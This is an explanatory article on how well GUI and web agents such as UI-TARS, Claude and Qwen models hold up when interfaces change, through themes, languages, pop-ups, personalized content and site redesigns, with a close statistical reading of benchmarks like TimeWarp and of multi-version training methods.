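UI-TARS's default score is higher here than in the main test, probably because the mix of tasks was different. In the other three versions, a larger screen helped. In the dark theme, the agent worked normally on the two smaller screens, but its score collapsed on the largest. The contrast between text and background is the same at every size, so low contrast can't be the whole explanation. UI-TARS may have been trained on few large dark screens, or this combination may have had a technical fault.

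In the dark theme, UI-TARS opened an app unrelated to the task in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default version. It also got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often. But it produced fewer invalid commands, about 0.7 per run instead of 2.1, so it was still giving well-formed commands but choosing the wrong targets.

The theme changes colors but not positions, so UI-TARS would have kept opening the calendar if it had memorized where the calendar link was. Memorization therefore doesn't explain the failure, and it was unlikely anyway because Ullrich and colleagues built these apps for their own test.

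The other styling results give little cause for concern, with one exception. Ullrich and colleagues tested popular web fonts and color palettes on three to-do tasks. UI-TARS succeeded every time with Inter and Open Sans but only a third of the time with Roboto, even though the three fonts look similar. With so few tasks, chance failures on one or two could explain the difference.

### German labels and extra text

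The instructions stayed the same when the apps switched to German, so an agent asked to open the calendar had to recognize the German word for "calendar".

Only Kimi-VL clearly failed when the interface changed from English to German. Its success at opening a named page fell from 93% to 0%. UI-TARS and GPT-4o scored about the same in both languages. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 75% to 82%. Ullrich and colleagues count this kind of gain as a significant improvement for some models, but 7 points is less than one standard error if each task had three attempts. In the smaller to-do test, UI-TARS and GPT-4o with the accessibility tree also completed every task in French and Spanish.

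Kimi-VL may have failed because it searches for exact words, or because it copes badly with any unfamiliar text on the page. Its success at opening a named page also fell to 12.5% when the apps contained adversarial text, even though the English labels were still there. Replacing the labels with English synonyms, such as "Agenda" for "Calendar", would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that matches exact words should fail with the synonyms too, while one that only reads German poorly should not.

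German, French and Spanish use the Latin alphabet and run from left to right. Arabic and Hebrew interfaces normally mirror the layout, so a menu on the left moves to the right. If an agent succeeds less often in Arabic or Hebrew, the cause could be the language or the new positions. Researchers could separate the two by also testing a mirrored page in English.

The changes to descriptions are harder to interpret because they can make an app more difficult to use. UI-TARS fell from 41% to 23% with misleading descriptions and to 19% with descriptions that were only longer, so the first drop doesn't show that the false information fooled it. The extra text may have cluttered the screenshot or pushed buttons down the page, and either would hurt an agent whether or not the text was true.

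Qwen2.5-VL did better with misleading descriptions than without them. Its overall success rose from 8% to 23%, and its success at opening a named page rose from 6% to 100%. On the other tasks, it opened an unrelated app in 36% of runs, up from 3%. With more text to click on, the model may have opened apps more often, both right and wrong ones.

### Differences that chance could explain

Claude Sonnet 4's scores in the eight versions of the app range from 69% to 82%, a spread of 13 points. The published success rates suggest that Claude had only three to five attempts at many of the tasks. With three or four attempts per task, chance alone would produce an average spread of roughly 11 to 13 points. GPT-4o's spread is smaller, at 6 points. The averages for these two models, the strongest tested, therefore give no good evidence that the version of the app mattered.

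Single tasks seem to show much larger effects. Ullrich and colleagues point out that Claude's success at forwarding a message ranged from 20% to 75% depending on the version. A rate of 20% may be one success in five attempts, and 75% may be three in four. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval for such small samples, because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when every attempt has the same result. For a success rate p̂ over R attempts, the interval is

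center = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/R) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R² ),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. One success in five gives an interval from 4% to 62%, and three in four gives one from 30% to 95%. The two overlap widely. This task is also one of the most variable of the fifteen, and picking out the most variable task makes large gaps likely even if no version is harder than another.

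The smaller models' success rates did vary by more than chance. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation of success across all versions was often more than twice that within a single version. Small samples exaggerate this comparison somewhat, but UI-TARS's sharp drop in the dark theme is far too large to be explained that way.

In tests of newer models on DigiWorld, the set of phone apps where the replay script failed, changing only the theme, the data, the starting screen or the task details was associated with average differences of 9 to 21 points, and none of the four stood out.

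Noise could make the four comparisons look alike, since each contains some, so their similarity doesn't establish that a new theme affects an agent about as much as new data does. The square of a measured difference is roughly the square of the real difference plus the square of the noise. If noise contributed 13 points, a measured difference of 21 points would leave a real one of about √(21² − 13²), or 16 points, while a measured difference of 9 points would leave nothing.

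### Pop-ups, small text and other disturbances

Wu and colleagues' RealGUINoise test used newer models, mostly GPT-5.5. Its best-of-three scores come from three attempts at each task on a clean page and three on a disturbed one, with a limit of ten steps. All seven agents did worse on the disturbed pages, with relative losses from 13.8% to 78.6%.

Relative losses look worse for agents that start with low scores. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%. The drops are similar, at 14.2 and 13.4 points, but the relative losses are 16.6% and 42.9%. The 78.6% loss was for AppAgent, a phone agent that went from 14 solved tasks to 3 out of 35. Mobile-Agent-E, the other phone agent, went from 14 to 9, which chance could explain. Even if no task changed from failure to success, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time if gains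 and losses were equally likely.

Those totals cover every kind of disturbance. The next table covers only the visual ones, including inverted colors, automatic page translation, pop-ups and small text.

| Agent | What the agent receives | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Messages and tool output, no screenshot | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | 10.1% |
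| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognized text and icons | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labeled screenshot and element text | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labeled screenshot and element list | 62.5% |

OpenManus lost about as much as Claude Computer Use, even though OpenManus never saw the screen and Claude worked only from it. Some visual disturbances, such as banners and translations, also change the text of a page, so OpenManus's loss may be real. But a loss of about 6% may also be ordinary variation between runs, in which case we can learn little from Claude's loss either. The phone figures are even less certain, because 12.5% and 62.5% are what an agent would get by losing one or five tasks out of eight.

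Results for individual disturbances fit the pattern in OpenApps. Blurring the page, removing its color or applying a washed-out night mode had almost no effect on performance, while embedding another page as a window inside it caused a 100% loss. Hiding or crowding the content seems to do more damage than recoloring it. Each web disturbance has only about five tasks, so the exact figures for single types are unreliable.

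Wu and colleagues also measured how far a disturbance changed the agent's route. Their action difference rate counts the steps that an editor would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to turn one run into the other, and divides the total by the number of steps N in the clean run:

action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If a clean run has five steps, and the disturbed run replaces two of them and adds one, the rate is 3/5, or 0.6. The agents' averages ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of substantial hidden disruption.

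An agent can also take different routes on two visits to the same unchanged page, and Wu and colleagues report no comparison between two clean runs. Their mildest disturbances allow a rough estimate of this variation. Among successful pairs, adding a shadow to the text gave a rate of only 0.24, compared with 1.60 for a pop-up with a tiny close button. If clean runs of the shadow tasks usually differed by much more than 0.24, the shadow rate would probably have been higher. Disturbances therefore probably change the agents' routes, but some of the 0.81 would have occurred without them.

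GPT-5.5 also judged whether runs succeeded. In a pilot study, it agreed with people in 94% of cases. However, a pop-up that confuses an agent could also confuse a judge that looks at the same screenshots, so errors might be more common in disturbed runs than in clean ones, which would distort the comparison.

### One request on ten people's phones

Two people who install the same app soon see different screens, because the app fills with their own messages, songs and recommendations. Park, Shim and Gong (2026) studied this in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* by filling ten simulated phone apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with content chosen to match the interests of ten invented users. Each app's controls and structure stayed the same. Most lists held 20 items in shuffled order.

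Each user had 120 tasks. Half had a target that appeared on every user's phone, such as the same Reddit post, and half had one from the user's own content. The instruction either named the target or described it, for example as a gardening post asking for flower ideas. Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks, but they succeeded for all ten users on only 17% to 26% of the task types.

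The second figure is low partly because the measure is strict. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success for each user would succeed for all ten only once in 1,024 cases. Park and colleagues found a much higher rate, which means that some task types are easy on every phone and that much of the variation is between tasks rather than between users.

Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users, a variation Park and colleagues call substantial. The gap was 6.9 points on the shared targets, which give the fairest comparison because the instruction and the correct item are the same on every phone. Each user's score comes from 360 results, from 60 tasks and six models. If these were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of ten equally easy phones. This part of the experiment therefore does not clearly show that success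 depends on whose phone the agent is using.

For personal targets, the gap was 13.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap larger than 12 points one time in 20, so this gap is only slightly above that threshold. But the users here had different targets, and one user's post may have an unmistakable title while another's resembles the posts around it. All six models also faced the same items, so one confusing item could lower a user's score once for each model. Park and colleagues used settings meant to remove randomness from the models' answers, but they report no repeated runs that would show how much variation remained.

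The analysis of individual steps has a different weakness. The models' completion rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower for steps on screens with personal content than for steps on screens that looked the same for everyone, but the steps themselves also differed. A typical step on a common screen is to open the billing history, which takes one tap on a fixed control. A typical step on a personal screen is to find one transaction in a long list, which would be harder even if every user had the same list.

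In such lists, agents often chose the wrong item before the right one had appeared on the screen. One model, asked for a particular Reddit post, opened another with a similar title instead of scrolling further. Agents succeeded 59.3% of the time when the instruction named the target and 40.7% when it only described the target. The difference between shared targets (53.5%) and personal ones (46.6%) was smaller and not statistically significant.

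Park and colleagues also looked at recordings from 83 real phone users. Six models predicted the next action from each screenshot, and they scored about 5 points lower on screens with text unique to one user. Personal content may not have caused the drop, because the tasks and apps also differed.

Park and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a model, one on content from a single user and the other on content from eight, with the same number of practice attempts. After five rounds, the eight-user version had a success rate 8.6 percentage points higher on ten test users, whose phones it had not practiced on. The researchers had chosen the training tasks partly because earlier models gave mixed results on them for those same ten users. This could inflate the overall benefit of training, but it applies equally to both versions, so it does not easily explain the difference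 between them.

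## The same task on older and newer versions of a site

The ten simulated phones had different content, but their controls were in the same places. A redesign usually changes the steps of a task. *MAGNET* (2026), a memory system for interface agents, distinguishes appearance drift, such as Twitter's icon becoming an X, from workflow drift, where an app changes how a task is done.

Workflow drift, where an update changes the steps a task takes, is common. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) compared 176 tasks on old and new versions of 20 popular apps, and only 44% took the same steps after the update. In the rest, steps appeared or disappeared, starting points moved, or controls got new names. El Hattami and colleagues show one such change in GitLab, where users of version 15.7 open a project's commit history by clicking the number of commits, while later versions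 have a separate History button.

An agent that has learned the old steps may fail on the new version even if it can read every label on the page.

### Six designs for each of three sites

*TimeWarp*, first posted in March 2026 by Ishmam and Marino of the University of Utah, tests agents on the same tasks across older and newer versions of three sites, with six front ends for each. One site is an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, one is a news site with articles from Wikinews, and one is a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon.

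Versions 1 to 5 are in historical order. The encyclopedia goes from Wikipedia's 2001 design to its current one, and the news site follows the BBC's from 1998 onward. The shop imitates Amazon in its first four versions and Temu in the fifth. Version 6 is a minimal design that belongs to no era and serves as a control.

Ishmam and Marino wrote all 231 goals by hand. One is to find how many sound bars cost less than $150, and another is to order the cheapest nuts and report the confirmation code. Fifty of the goals involve more than one site. A program checks the agent's final answer for 229 goals, and a language model judges the other two. The agent has at most 30 steps.

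The site's design affects the steps needed to search the encyclopedia. Version 1 has its search box at the bottom of the page and requires an article's exact title, while version 6 suggests titles as the agent types. Several models, especially those working from images, never found the box in version 1 and kept clicking things that were not clickable.

Newer designs also add complications. Version 5 of the news site hides its search box behind an icon, and version 5 of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The shop's first three versions put product details on separate pages, while versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs, so an agent checking a product's features has to leave the page only in the first three.

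People scored 97.1% (100 of the 103 test goals) on every version, and Ishmam and Marino conclude that the versions don't change how hard the goals are. But the identical scores are weak evidence that the designs are equally easy to use, because they partly result from the test procedure. Participants first tried each goal on one randomly chosen version, then retried on all six only the goals they had failed and the harder ones they had solved. The other goals apparently counted as solved on every version after a success on one.

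### Reading the page or looking at it

*TimeWarp* tested only small, open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) as agents. One of them, the vision-language model Qwen-3 VL 8B, attempted the test goals with four kinds of observation and without training on these sites. The table gives its success rates in percent.

| Observation | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
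| HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Set-of-marks | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Plain screenshot | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Only the set-of-marks spread is too large to be due to chance. The results for the two text formats are not clear evidence that the site's version matters, since chance alone would produce an average spread of about 6 points at these success rates.

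Every row uses the same model and the same goals, so the difference must come from how the model receives the page. On version 1, it solved 27.8% of the goals from HTML but only 2.6% from labeled screenshots. Ishmam and Marino note that older pages have simpler code but are often harder to navigate by eye, which would help a model given HTML and hurt one given screenshots.

The sharpest rise with set-of-marks is between versions 3 and 4, from 7.8% to 21.4%. The number of clickable elements changes little between these versions on all three sites, so crowded screenshots are unlikely to explain the difference. Version 4 may look more familiar to the model because it imitates Wikipedia's designs from 2005 to 2022 and Amazon's from 2015 to 2025, which were probably common in the model's original training data. Its shop also needs fewer page changes. The model had not practiced on these reconstructed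 sites, so the spread doesn't show that it had memorized their layouts.

Other models using set-of-marks varied less. Gemma-3 12B averaged 11.0%, close to Qwen-3 VL's 11.9%, but its spread was only 7.4 points, so a low average doesn't necessarily produce a wide spread.

With plain screenshots, Qwen-3 VL scored too low for any version to lower its success much further. This may be because the published list of actions lets agents click or type only by giving an element's number, and a plain screenshot shows no numbers. If the same list applied in this setting, an agent could still go directly to a web address or guess an answer, but it could not reliably press a button. Gemma did better, at 8.8%, with a spread of 2.6 points, which is well within what chance could produce. We can't tell from these results whether an agent that clicks coordinates would cope with a redesign.

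*TimeWarp* also reports a flip rate, defined here as the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. It was 75.3% for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, before training. Ishmam and Marino treat such a goal as evidence that the version caused the failure, but chance can do the same. Suppose an agent has a 20.4% chance of solving any goal on any version, and attempts each goal once per version. The chance that its six results are neither all failures nor all successes is

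1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶ ≈ 75%.

This shows that the flip rate across six versions can be high even when the version makes no difference. It is not an estimate of the noise in the published figure, because real goals differ in difficulty and the experiment used three runs.

### What training on one version does

Ishmam and Marino trained three text models on the accessibility tree: Qwen-3 4B, a "Thinking" variant that writes out long reasoning before it acts, and Llama-3.1 8B. The training data were successful attempts by GPT-5, about 126 per version. The models learned to imitate GPT-5's whole response, including its reasoning, plan, notes and action. The table shows results, in percent, for the models without this training, trained only on version 1, and trained only on version 5.

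| Model | Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| | Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| | Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Nothing | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| | Version 1 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
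| | Version 5 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 12.9 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Version 1 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| | Version 5 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 16.5 |

After training on version 1, Qwen-3 4B scores steadily lower from version 1 to version 5. Harder pages cannot easily explain this, because the untrained model's scores vary little across versions. The clearest case is version 6, where the untrained model does best but training on version 1 lowered its score from 23.0% to 12.9%. The losses on versions 5 and 6 are each more than three standard errors, while those on versions 3 and 4 could be due to chance.

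From version 1 to version 5, the trained model's score falls by 13.3 points and the untrained model's by 3.2, so training accounts for about 10 points of the drop. The model trained on version 5 shows an effect of nearly the same size in the other direction. It scores 6.5 points lower on version 1 than on version 5, while the untrained model scores 3.2 points higher, a difference of 9.7 points.

However, training barely improved Qwen-3 4B's score, even on the version it practiced on. The score rose by 1.0 point on version 1 and 1.3 points on version 5, both well within chance variation. A model that had simply memorized the site should have improved on its practice version.

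Of the other two models, Llama improved on every version, including those it had not trained on, seemingly because it could barely do the tasks before training. Any practice at producing valid actions would probably have helped it. The Thinking model got worse on every version, even the one it had trained on. Comparing either model only with itself before training would miss any reliance on the version it trained on.

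### Separating the version from the training

Comparing the two trained copies of each model is fairer. One was trained on version 1 and the other on version 5, with the same method and about the same amount of data. Any damage training does to general abilities should affect both copies, and so should any extra difficulty in version 5. Neither would make each copy do better on the version it was trained on.

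The next table averages the results for versions 1 and 5. "Same version" means that a copy took the test on the version it had trained on, and "other version" means that it took the test on the version the other copy had trained on.

| Model | Untrained | Same version | Other version | Advantage of same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.4% | 21.6% | 11.7% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 27.0% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.2 points |
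| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.6% | 16.4% | 10.4% | 6.0 points |

All three models do better on the version they practiced on. If the attempts are independent, the evidence for this is strong for Qwen-3 4B (an advantage of about 4.7 standard errors), good for Llama (about 3.1) and modest for the Thinking model (about 2.1). The three runs behind each score appear to repeat the test rather than the training, so training the models again could give somewhat different numbers.

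The models therefore learned something specific to a version of the site. They received text and clicked by element number, so they could have learned the numbers but not positions on the screen. In one published example, a trained model searches the news site by typing into element 23. If the search box always has that number on the practice version, a model can learn to write "23" without looking for a search box, like the stored-identifier policy for the Submit button. The models could equally have learned the site's labels or the order of steps.

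Researchers could test whether a model relies on stored element numbers by renumbering the elements on the practice version and changing nothing else. A model that relies on those numbers would fail, while one that relies on labels or on a sequence of steps would not.

### Does a bigger redesign do more harm?

*TimeWarp* gives a mathematical argument that it should. Let L_v(θ) be the average error that a model θ makes in imitating GPT-5 on version v, measured by the negative log-probability of GPT-5's responses. The distance between versions u and v is the largest difference in this error for any model under consideration:

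disc(u, v) = max over θ of |L_u(θ) − L_v(θ)|.

No single model's difference can exceed the largest one, so a model trained on version v must satisfy

L_u(θ) ≤ L_v(θ) + disc(u, v).

For example, if a model's average error is 0.5 on its training version and the distance to a new version is 0.3, its error on the new version is at most 0.8. This is an upper limit and doesn't predict the actual error. The error also measures how poorly the model imitates GPT-5 rather than whether it completes the task, and calculating the distance requires recordings from the new version. Ishmam and Marino therefore treat the bound as showing only a direction.

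In five of the six trained rows, the score is lowest on the version furthest in time from the practice version, which fits this direction. The pattern is weak for the versions in between. Only Qwen-3 4B trained on version 1 has a score that falls at every step. Llama trained on version 1 scores 17.8% on version 4, almost the same as on version 1, and Qwen-3 4B trained on version 5 does better on version 2 than on version 4.

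Time may be a poor measure of how much a page has changed. On the news site, the average length of the accessibility tree stays between 4,084 and 4,195 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) in the first three versions, then drops to 2,456 in version 4. The encyclopedia's longest version has only 1.1 times as many tokens as its shortest, compared with 4.0 times for the shop. If larger changes cause larger losses, we should expect most of the losses on the shop and the news site.

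Ishmam and Marino also trained the three text models on version 6 by plain behavior cloning, which imitates only GPT-5's actions. On the news site, these models averaged about 5% on version 5 and more than 20% on the other versions. Version 5's hidden search box may explain the gap, because a model that has learned to begin by typing a query would fail there. The extra click may also be hard for small models in general, but they can manage it, since Qwen-3 4B solved 44% of the news goals on version 5 after training on all six versions.

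### When training damages the model

Across all the sites, plain cloning on version 6 gave Qwen-3 4B no advantage on that version. Its score there fell from 23.0% before training to 18.1%, and it scored between 17.5% and 23.0% on the other five versions. Adding more recordings from version 6 soon stopped helping. The Thinking model fell from 29.5% to 11.0% on version 6 and scored even lower on the other versions. Only Llama improved, reaching 6.5% on version 6 and at most 4.5% on any other version.

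Leaving out the reasoning may explain much of this. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on answers without reasoning can stop a model from producing valid reasoning at all. In a test with chemistry questions, two adjustments to the training prevented a complete collapse, but only 62% and 54% of responses then contained valid reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the teacher's reasoning from the training data also lowered a web agent's success on WebArena, from 41.5% to 33.6%.

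This can't fully explain the Thinking model's losses in the earlier table, because its training did include GPT-5's reasoning. Ishmam and Marino suggest that copying another model's style may have constrained the model's own reasoning. They also note that their training used inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens, while the model's original training allowed 256,000. Their examples show the change in style. Before training, the model reasons at length about which of two plane crashes was deadlier, then answers wrongly without opening either article. After training, it writes one sentence of reasoning and a seven-step plan, then starts to search.

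The teacher's reasoning may also have been a poor model to copy. GPT-5 worked from a human-checked plan that ended with the correct answer, while the student received only the goal. A student that imitates such a teacher could learn to act confidently before it has found the information it needs. Ishmam and Marino did not test this, but the form of the reasoning can matter. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* reports that a student scored 24.4% instead of 41.5% when trained on recordings from a teacher allowed to think longer, possibly because the teacher put less of its reasoning into the visible text.

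After training on version 1, the Thinking model scored 14.5 points lower than before on that same version and 15.2 points lower on version 5. A researcher who tested only version 5 might have blamed its unfamiliar design and mistaken the damage from training for reliance on a memorized layout.

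## Training on many interfaces instead of one

All three text models in *TimeWarp* did better on the version of a site they were trained on than on the version they were not. The obvious remedy is to train on several versions, so that the layout changes while the task stays the same. Whether this helps depends on how many versions there are, how they differ and what the model is trained to imitate.

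### Why a changing cue loses its value

When a Submit button never moves, clicking a memorized position fits the training recordings as well as reading the label does. If the recordings instead cover five layouts equally, each with the button in a different place, a model that ignores the screen can do no better than assign each position a probability of 1/5, for a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6. A model that finds the button by its label can still reach zero loss. Reinforcement learning on these layouts also favors reading the label, because a memorized click earns the reward in only one attempt out of five.

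Training on several layouts makes a model less likely to rely on a cue, but only if the cue differs between them. If five layouts all label the button "Submit", the model can still find it by searching for that exact word. With only a few layouts, a model can also learn to recognize each one and memorize where to click in it. This gets harder as the number of layouts grows.

The idea is older than web agents. In robotics, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained a vision model entirely on simulated images with random textures, lighting and colors. A model trained on images of a table in thousands of unrealistic colors can treat a real table as another variation. The trained model located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

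Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, studied 16 video games with levels generated by a program. Agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and they needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. *B-MoCA* (2024), a benchmark for phone agents, randomizes the interface's icon positions and sizes, wallpaper and language.

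### What a theorem promises

*TimeWarp* includes a theorem on how the number of training versions affects performance on a new one. Suppose the k training versions are random draws from all the designs a site might have, and each provides M training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set Θ of possible models satisfies

expected loss on a new version ≤ training loss + B√(C / 2kM) + B√(C / 2k),

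where B is the largest possible loss on one example and C = ln(4|Θ| / δ).

The first square root accounts for the chance that the examples don't represent their own version well, and it shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The second accounts for the chance that the versions don't represent future designs well, and it depends only on k. Adding a million examples from the same version would leave the second term unchanged, while training on five versions instead of one would divide it by √5, or about 2.2.

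The theorem indicates the direction of the effect but gives no useful estimate of its size. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(64 billion) possible settings, so C is about 44 billion. With five versions, the second square root alone is about 67,000 times the largest possible loss. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that the constants are very large and that real versions of a site form a sequence, not a random sample.

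### One plan, six versions

A recording made on one version of a site is little use on another, because the steps and the element numbers change. Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, has people write a plan once and leaves the recording to a stronger model:

1. Three language models draft a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person works through the task on one version of the site, corrects the plan and adds checkpoints. The plan must not depend on the version. A typical step is to type "Biology" in the search box and press Enter, which makes sense wherever the box is.
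3. GPT-5, the teacher, receives the goal, the answer and the plan, and carries out the task on each of the six versions. The site resets before every attempt.
4. A checker discards the failed attempts. Of 768 attempts, 757 passed.
5. The student, a smaller model, learns to imitate the successful recordings. It receives the goal but not the human-checked plan.

In a test with 20 goals, people spent an average of 27 seconds per goal on the plans, compared with almost two minutes for standard annotation. Without their corrections, the teacher succeeded on only 60% to 70% of tasks in a small trial. A weaker teacher would also fail more often on the versions that are harder to use, so the student would see fewer examples of them.

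Discarding failures made little difference here. When Ishmam and Marino left them in, Qwen-3 4B scored 38.1% on version 6, compared with 38.5% without them. But there were only 11 failures, so this is not evidence that students can learn safely from bad recordings.

### What the student imitates

Each of the teacher's responses, y, has four parts: thinking c, a plan p, memory notes m and an action a. The student sees a history h, which consists of the current page and its own earlier responses. Training minimizes

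L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | h)],

where the average E runs over all recorded steps. Ordinary behavior cloning has the same form but replaces y with the action alone. Because the student writes the four parts in a fixed order, the log-probability splits into a sum:

log π(y | h) = log π(c | h) + log π(p | h, c) + log π(m | h, c, p) + log π(a | h, c, p, m).

The last term trains the student to choose an action that follows from the plan and notes it has just written. This could be useful when versions differ, because a plan such as "search for the article, then check its date" still works if the search box is element 23 in one version and element 41 in another.

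The next table shows average success over all six versions, in percent.

| Training | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
| Actions only, version 6 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Actions only, all six versions | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Actions and thinking, all six versions | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Full responses, all six versions | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

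Qwen-3 4B and Llama benefited from interface variety only when they imitated the teacher's full responses, with scores rising from 20.4% to 37.7% and from 0.7% to 27.0%, respectively. When they imitated only actions, they did no better with six versions than with one, even though six versions also meant about six times as many recordings. The Thinking model never recovered its untrained score.

Plans seem to be the most useful addition. In a separate test of Qwen-3 4B on version 6, adding plans to action-only training raised success from 23.3% to 29.5%, while adding thinking or memory notes raised it to about 25% or 26%. Adding all three raised it to 38.5%. Smaller differences in this test mean little, since action-only training scored 23.3% here but 18.1% and 16.5% on the same version in the experiments above.

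### Five versions and an unseen sixth

To test whether varied training carries over to a new design, Ishmam and Marino trained the models on versions 1 to 5 and kept version 6 for testing. On version 6, training raised Qwen-3 4B's score from 23.0% to 29.7% and Llama's from 0.8% to 26.2%, but the Thinking model's score fell from 29.5% to 27.9%.

All three models trained on five versions did much better on version 6 than models trained on a single version. But they also had more data, roughly 630 recordings instead of 126, and *TimeWarp* describes no attempt to equalize the amounts. The extra recordings added practice on the same goals but no new tasks.

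The published scores offer a partial check on whether adding four versions helps mainly through variety or through more practice. If variety matters most, the model should improve much more on the unseen version than on the one it had already trained on, whereas more practice should help about equally on both. The table shows each model's success, in percent, after training on one version and after training on five.

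| Model and its single training version | On that version: one → five | On unseen version 6: one → five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, version 1 | 23.0 → 31.7 (+8.7) | 12.9 → 29.7 (+16.8) |
| Qwen-3 4B, version 5 | 20.1 → 31.0 (+10.9) | 17.8 → 29.7 (+11.9) |
| Thinking, version 1 | 14.6 → 33.0 (+18.4) | 13.3 → 27.9 (+14.6) |
| Thinking, version 5 | 18.4 → 32.7 (+14.3) | 15.9 → 27.9 (+12.0) |
| Llama, version 1 | 18.1 → 29.1 (+11.0) | 11.7 → 26.2 (+14.5) |
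| Llama, version 5 | 14.6 → 24.3 (+9.7) | 16.5 → 26.2 (+9.7) |

The average gain is 13.3 points on the unseen version and 12.2 on the familiar one, so most of the improvement looks like general progress at the tasks rather than a special ability to handle new designs. Only Qwen-3 4B trained on version 1 gained noticeably more on the unseen version, and the difference between its two gains has a margin of error of about 9 points.

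This check can't rule out variety, because seeing five designs might stop a model from memorizing the quirks of 126 recordings, which would also help on the familiar version. A fair control would have GPT-5 record every goal five times on one version. The goals and the number of recordings and training steps would then match the five-version set, and only the variety would differ.

Comparisons between models trained on one version and models trained on several need to match the number of training steps, because it affects the score. Qwen-3 4B trained on all six versions reached 31.4% on version 6 after one pass through the data, 38.5% after three and 30.1% after five. With three passes each, the single-version models trained for about a fifth as many steps as the five-version models.

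Training on all six versions also made Qwen-3 4B more consistent, with its flip rate falling from 75.3% to 63.8%. A higher success rate does not explain this, since an agent with a 37.7% chance of success on every goal and version would succeed on some versions and fail on others for about 94% of goals. After training, success depended more on the goal and less on the version or on luck. *TimeWarp* reports no flip rate for a model trained on one version, so we can't say how much of the change comes from the variety of versions.

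### Learning one version after another

Developers rarely have all the versions of a site at once, so they might train an agent on the current site and train it again after each redesign. Ishmam and Marino tried this by training Qwen-3 4B and Llama on version 6 and then on version 1. After training on version 1, both models did worse on version 6 than they had before it.

These results suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The amount of data can't explain the loss, because the second round only added recordings. Version 1 may instead have been bad training material, since training on it alone also left two of the three models well below their untrained scores on version 6. Mixing old recordings into the second round would show whether the training order caused the loss.

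Adding variety through recordings from different websites and tasks can also hurt performance. Training on recordings from WebArena-Lite, a smaller selection of WebArena tasks, before training on *TimeWarp* lowered the models' scores on version 6.

### When altered screenshots did not help

Wang and colleagues produced training data as well as test cases with their program for altering archived pages. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on either 6,500 or about 25,000 examples from pages with new styles, smaller text and 70% zoom. For comparison, they also trained it on 25,000 unaltered examples from five public grounding datasets.

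They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of training that leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and d columns, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + BA,

up to a fixed scaling factor, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank. With d = 4,000 and r = 8, W has 16 million weights, but B and A together have only 64,000. Wang and colleagues used rank 8, which let training adjust numbers equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters.

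| Training data | Accuracy on original pages | Drop at 70% zoom, direct | Drop at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500, restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
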